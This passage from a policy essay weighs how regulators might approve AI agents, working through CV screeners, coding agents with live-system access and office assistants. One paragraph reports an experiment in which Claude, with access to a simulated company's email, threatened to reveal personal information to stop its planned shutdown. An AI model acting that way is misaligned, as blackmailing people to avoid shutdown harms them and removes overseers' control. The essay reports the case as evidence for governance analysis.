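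The rule on updates may matter most, since vendors change agents far more often than companies change foods. A later Microsoft Research podcast episode, *AI Testing and Evaluation*, contrasts the rigid testing of drugs and medical devices with a more adaptive approach to genome editing. However, a 2022 law made device regulation more flexible by letting the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with a device, so the maker can make those changes without a new application.

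An agent's vendor could submit a similar plan. The vendor would need new approval for any update that added a listed use or a dangerous permission, or pushed test results outside a range set in the original approval. It would notify the authority of other updates, and could release an urgent security fix before reporting it. The authority should compare each version with the one it approved, because many small updates could otherwise add up to a very different agent without any one of them needing new approval.

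### Classifying three agents

The table shows where each position would place three common kinds of agent if governments required approval.

| Agent | Classified by use | Classified by ability or permissions | No approval in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV screener | Needs approval, because ranking applicants is a listed use | Probably outside, since it needs no dangerous skill and few permissions | On sale, with discrimination law afterwards |
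| Coding agent with access to live systems | Usually outside, unless it is a safety component of critical infrastructure | Needs approval, because it can run code and change systems that others rely on | On sale, with liability and incident reports |
| General office assistant | Depends on whether the vendor has excluded the listed uses | Depends on its skill and on which permissions it comes with | On sale, with limits on particular actions |

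**The CV screener** is the easiest case for classification by use, because its purpose is clear and its main harm, unfair rejection, is well known. Nannini and colleagues say it typically reads CVs, ranks candidates, schedules interviews, drafts rejections and sometimes conducts a first interview by chat. Supporters of capability classes would mostly not require approval for it. The main dispute is between people who want approval before deployment and people who would rely on discrimination law once it is in use.

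Testing before deployment can detect bias that would be hard to spot once an agent is in use. Suppose the agent invites 10 per cent of male applicants and 8 per cent of equally qualified women to interview. An employer with 200 applicants of each sex would expect to invite 20 men and 16 women, a difference that could easily be chance. By the usual statistical standards, detecting the gap reliably would take about 3,200 applicants of each sex. Few employers have that many for one kind of job, but a tester could run thousands of invented applications through the software in a day.

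That does not show that the product should need an authority's approval, because a vendor could run the same test under the AI Act's existing duties. The authority could learn more by running the agent with the criteria of perhaps twenty employers. If the gap stayed about the same, the fault would lie in the product, and one approval could deal with it. If the gap varied widely, approving the product would reveal little about the gap at any particular employer, and checking each deployment would be more useful. Comparing the agent with human recruiters would also matter, because delaying an agent that discriminates less than they do would leave applicants worse off.

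**The coding agent** is the opposite case. It writes and tests code, submits changes and, in this example, installs them on the systems that customers are using. Nannini and colleagues find that this kind of agent generally faces only transparency duties under the AI Act, although the draft European cybersecurity standard lists running open-ended code as a risk. If a clothing retailer and a water company used the same agent, only the water company's use might be on the list, even though an error at the retailer could expose the addresses of a million customers.

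People who classify by ability would cover both firms but disagree about how to measure ability. A mediocre agent that can delete a live database may be more dangerous than an excellent one that works only on a copy. METR finds that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding tasks. That is evidence of skill, but weaker evidence of how an agent acts when a live system behaves unexpectedly. Permissions look like the better test here. A named exclusion could cover agents that work only on a copy, with a person approving each change to the live system.

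The case against requiring approval is good for many of these agents. The firm that gives an agent access usually suffers first when it breaks something, so it already has a reason to keep backups and limit what the agent can do. The case is weaker where the losses fall on outsiders, as when customers' data leaks. Incident records could help test this argument if they included the number of serious failures per 10,000 changes by agents and by engineers with the same access, and the share of those failures that hurt people outside the firm. If agents failed no more often than engineers, and their failures mostly hurt the firms using them, approval would be hard to justify for ordinary firms. It might still make sense for water and power systems, and for AI companies that let an unreleased agent work on their own research computers.

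A general office assistant is the hardest agent to classify, because a manager can ask it at any time to choose among job applicants. Under classification by use, whether it needs approval depends on which uses the vendor excludes, while classification by general ability would cover most agents. Opponents of approval see the office assistant as the strongest example of why nobody can draw a line between agents that need approval and agents that don't.

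Permissions help less here than with the coding agent, because the assistant can do harm with ordinary permissions. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic gave its model Claude a broad goal and access to a simulated company's email. Using only its ability to read and send email, Claude learned that managers planned to shut it down and threatened to disclose personal information it had found in the messages unless they dropped the plan.

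Data on how often people use assistants for listed uses would help narrow the disagreement. If an assistant performed 10 million tasks a day and one in 10,000 involved choosing between job applicants or judging a person's credit, it would influence about 1,000 such decisions daily. That is a tiny share of its work but more than many specialised products handle, so the authority would have to decide in advance whether to judge assistants by the share or the total number of such tasks. Vendors could provide the figures from a sample of logs, but someone would first have to decide who may read customers' instructions.

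Testing could also show whether exclusions work. Testers could give the assistant thousands of requests, including disguised ones that never mention recruitment, and measure how often it refuses hiring work and how often it wrongly refuses something harmless. If it refused nearly all the disguised requests, the vendor could keep it outside the class and sell a separately approved hiring tool. If it missed most of them, a ban on hiring in the terms of service would do little to protect applicants, just as the feed-only condition on StarLink corn did little to protect people who bought taco shells.
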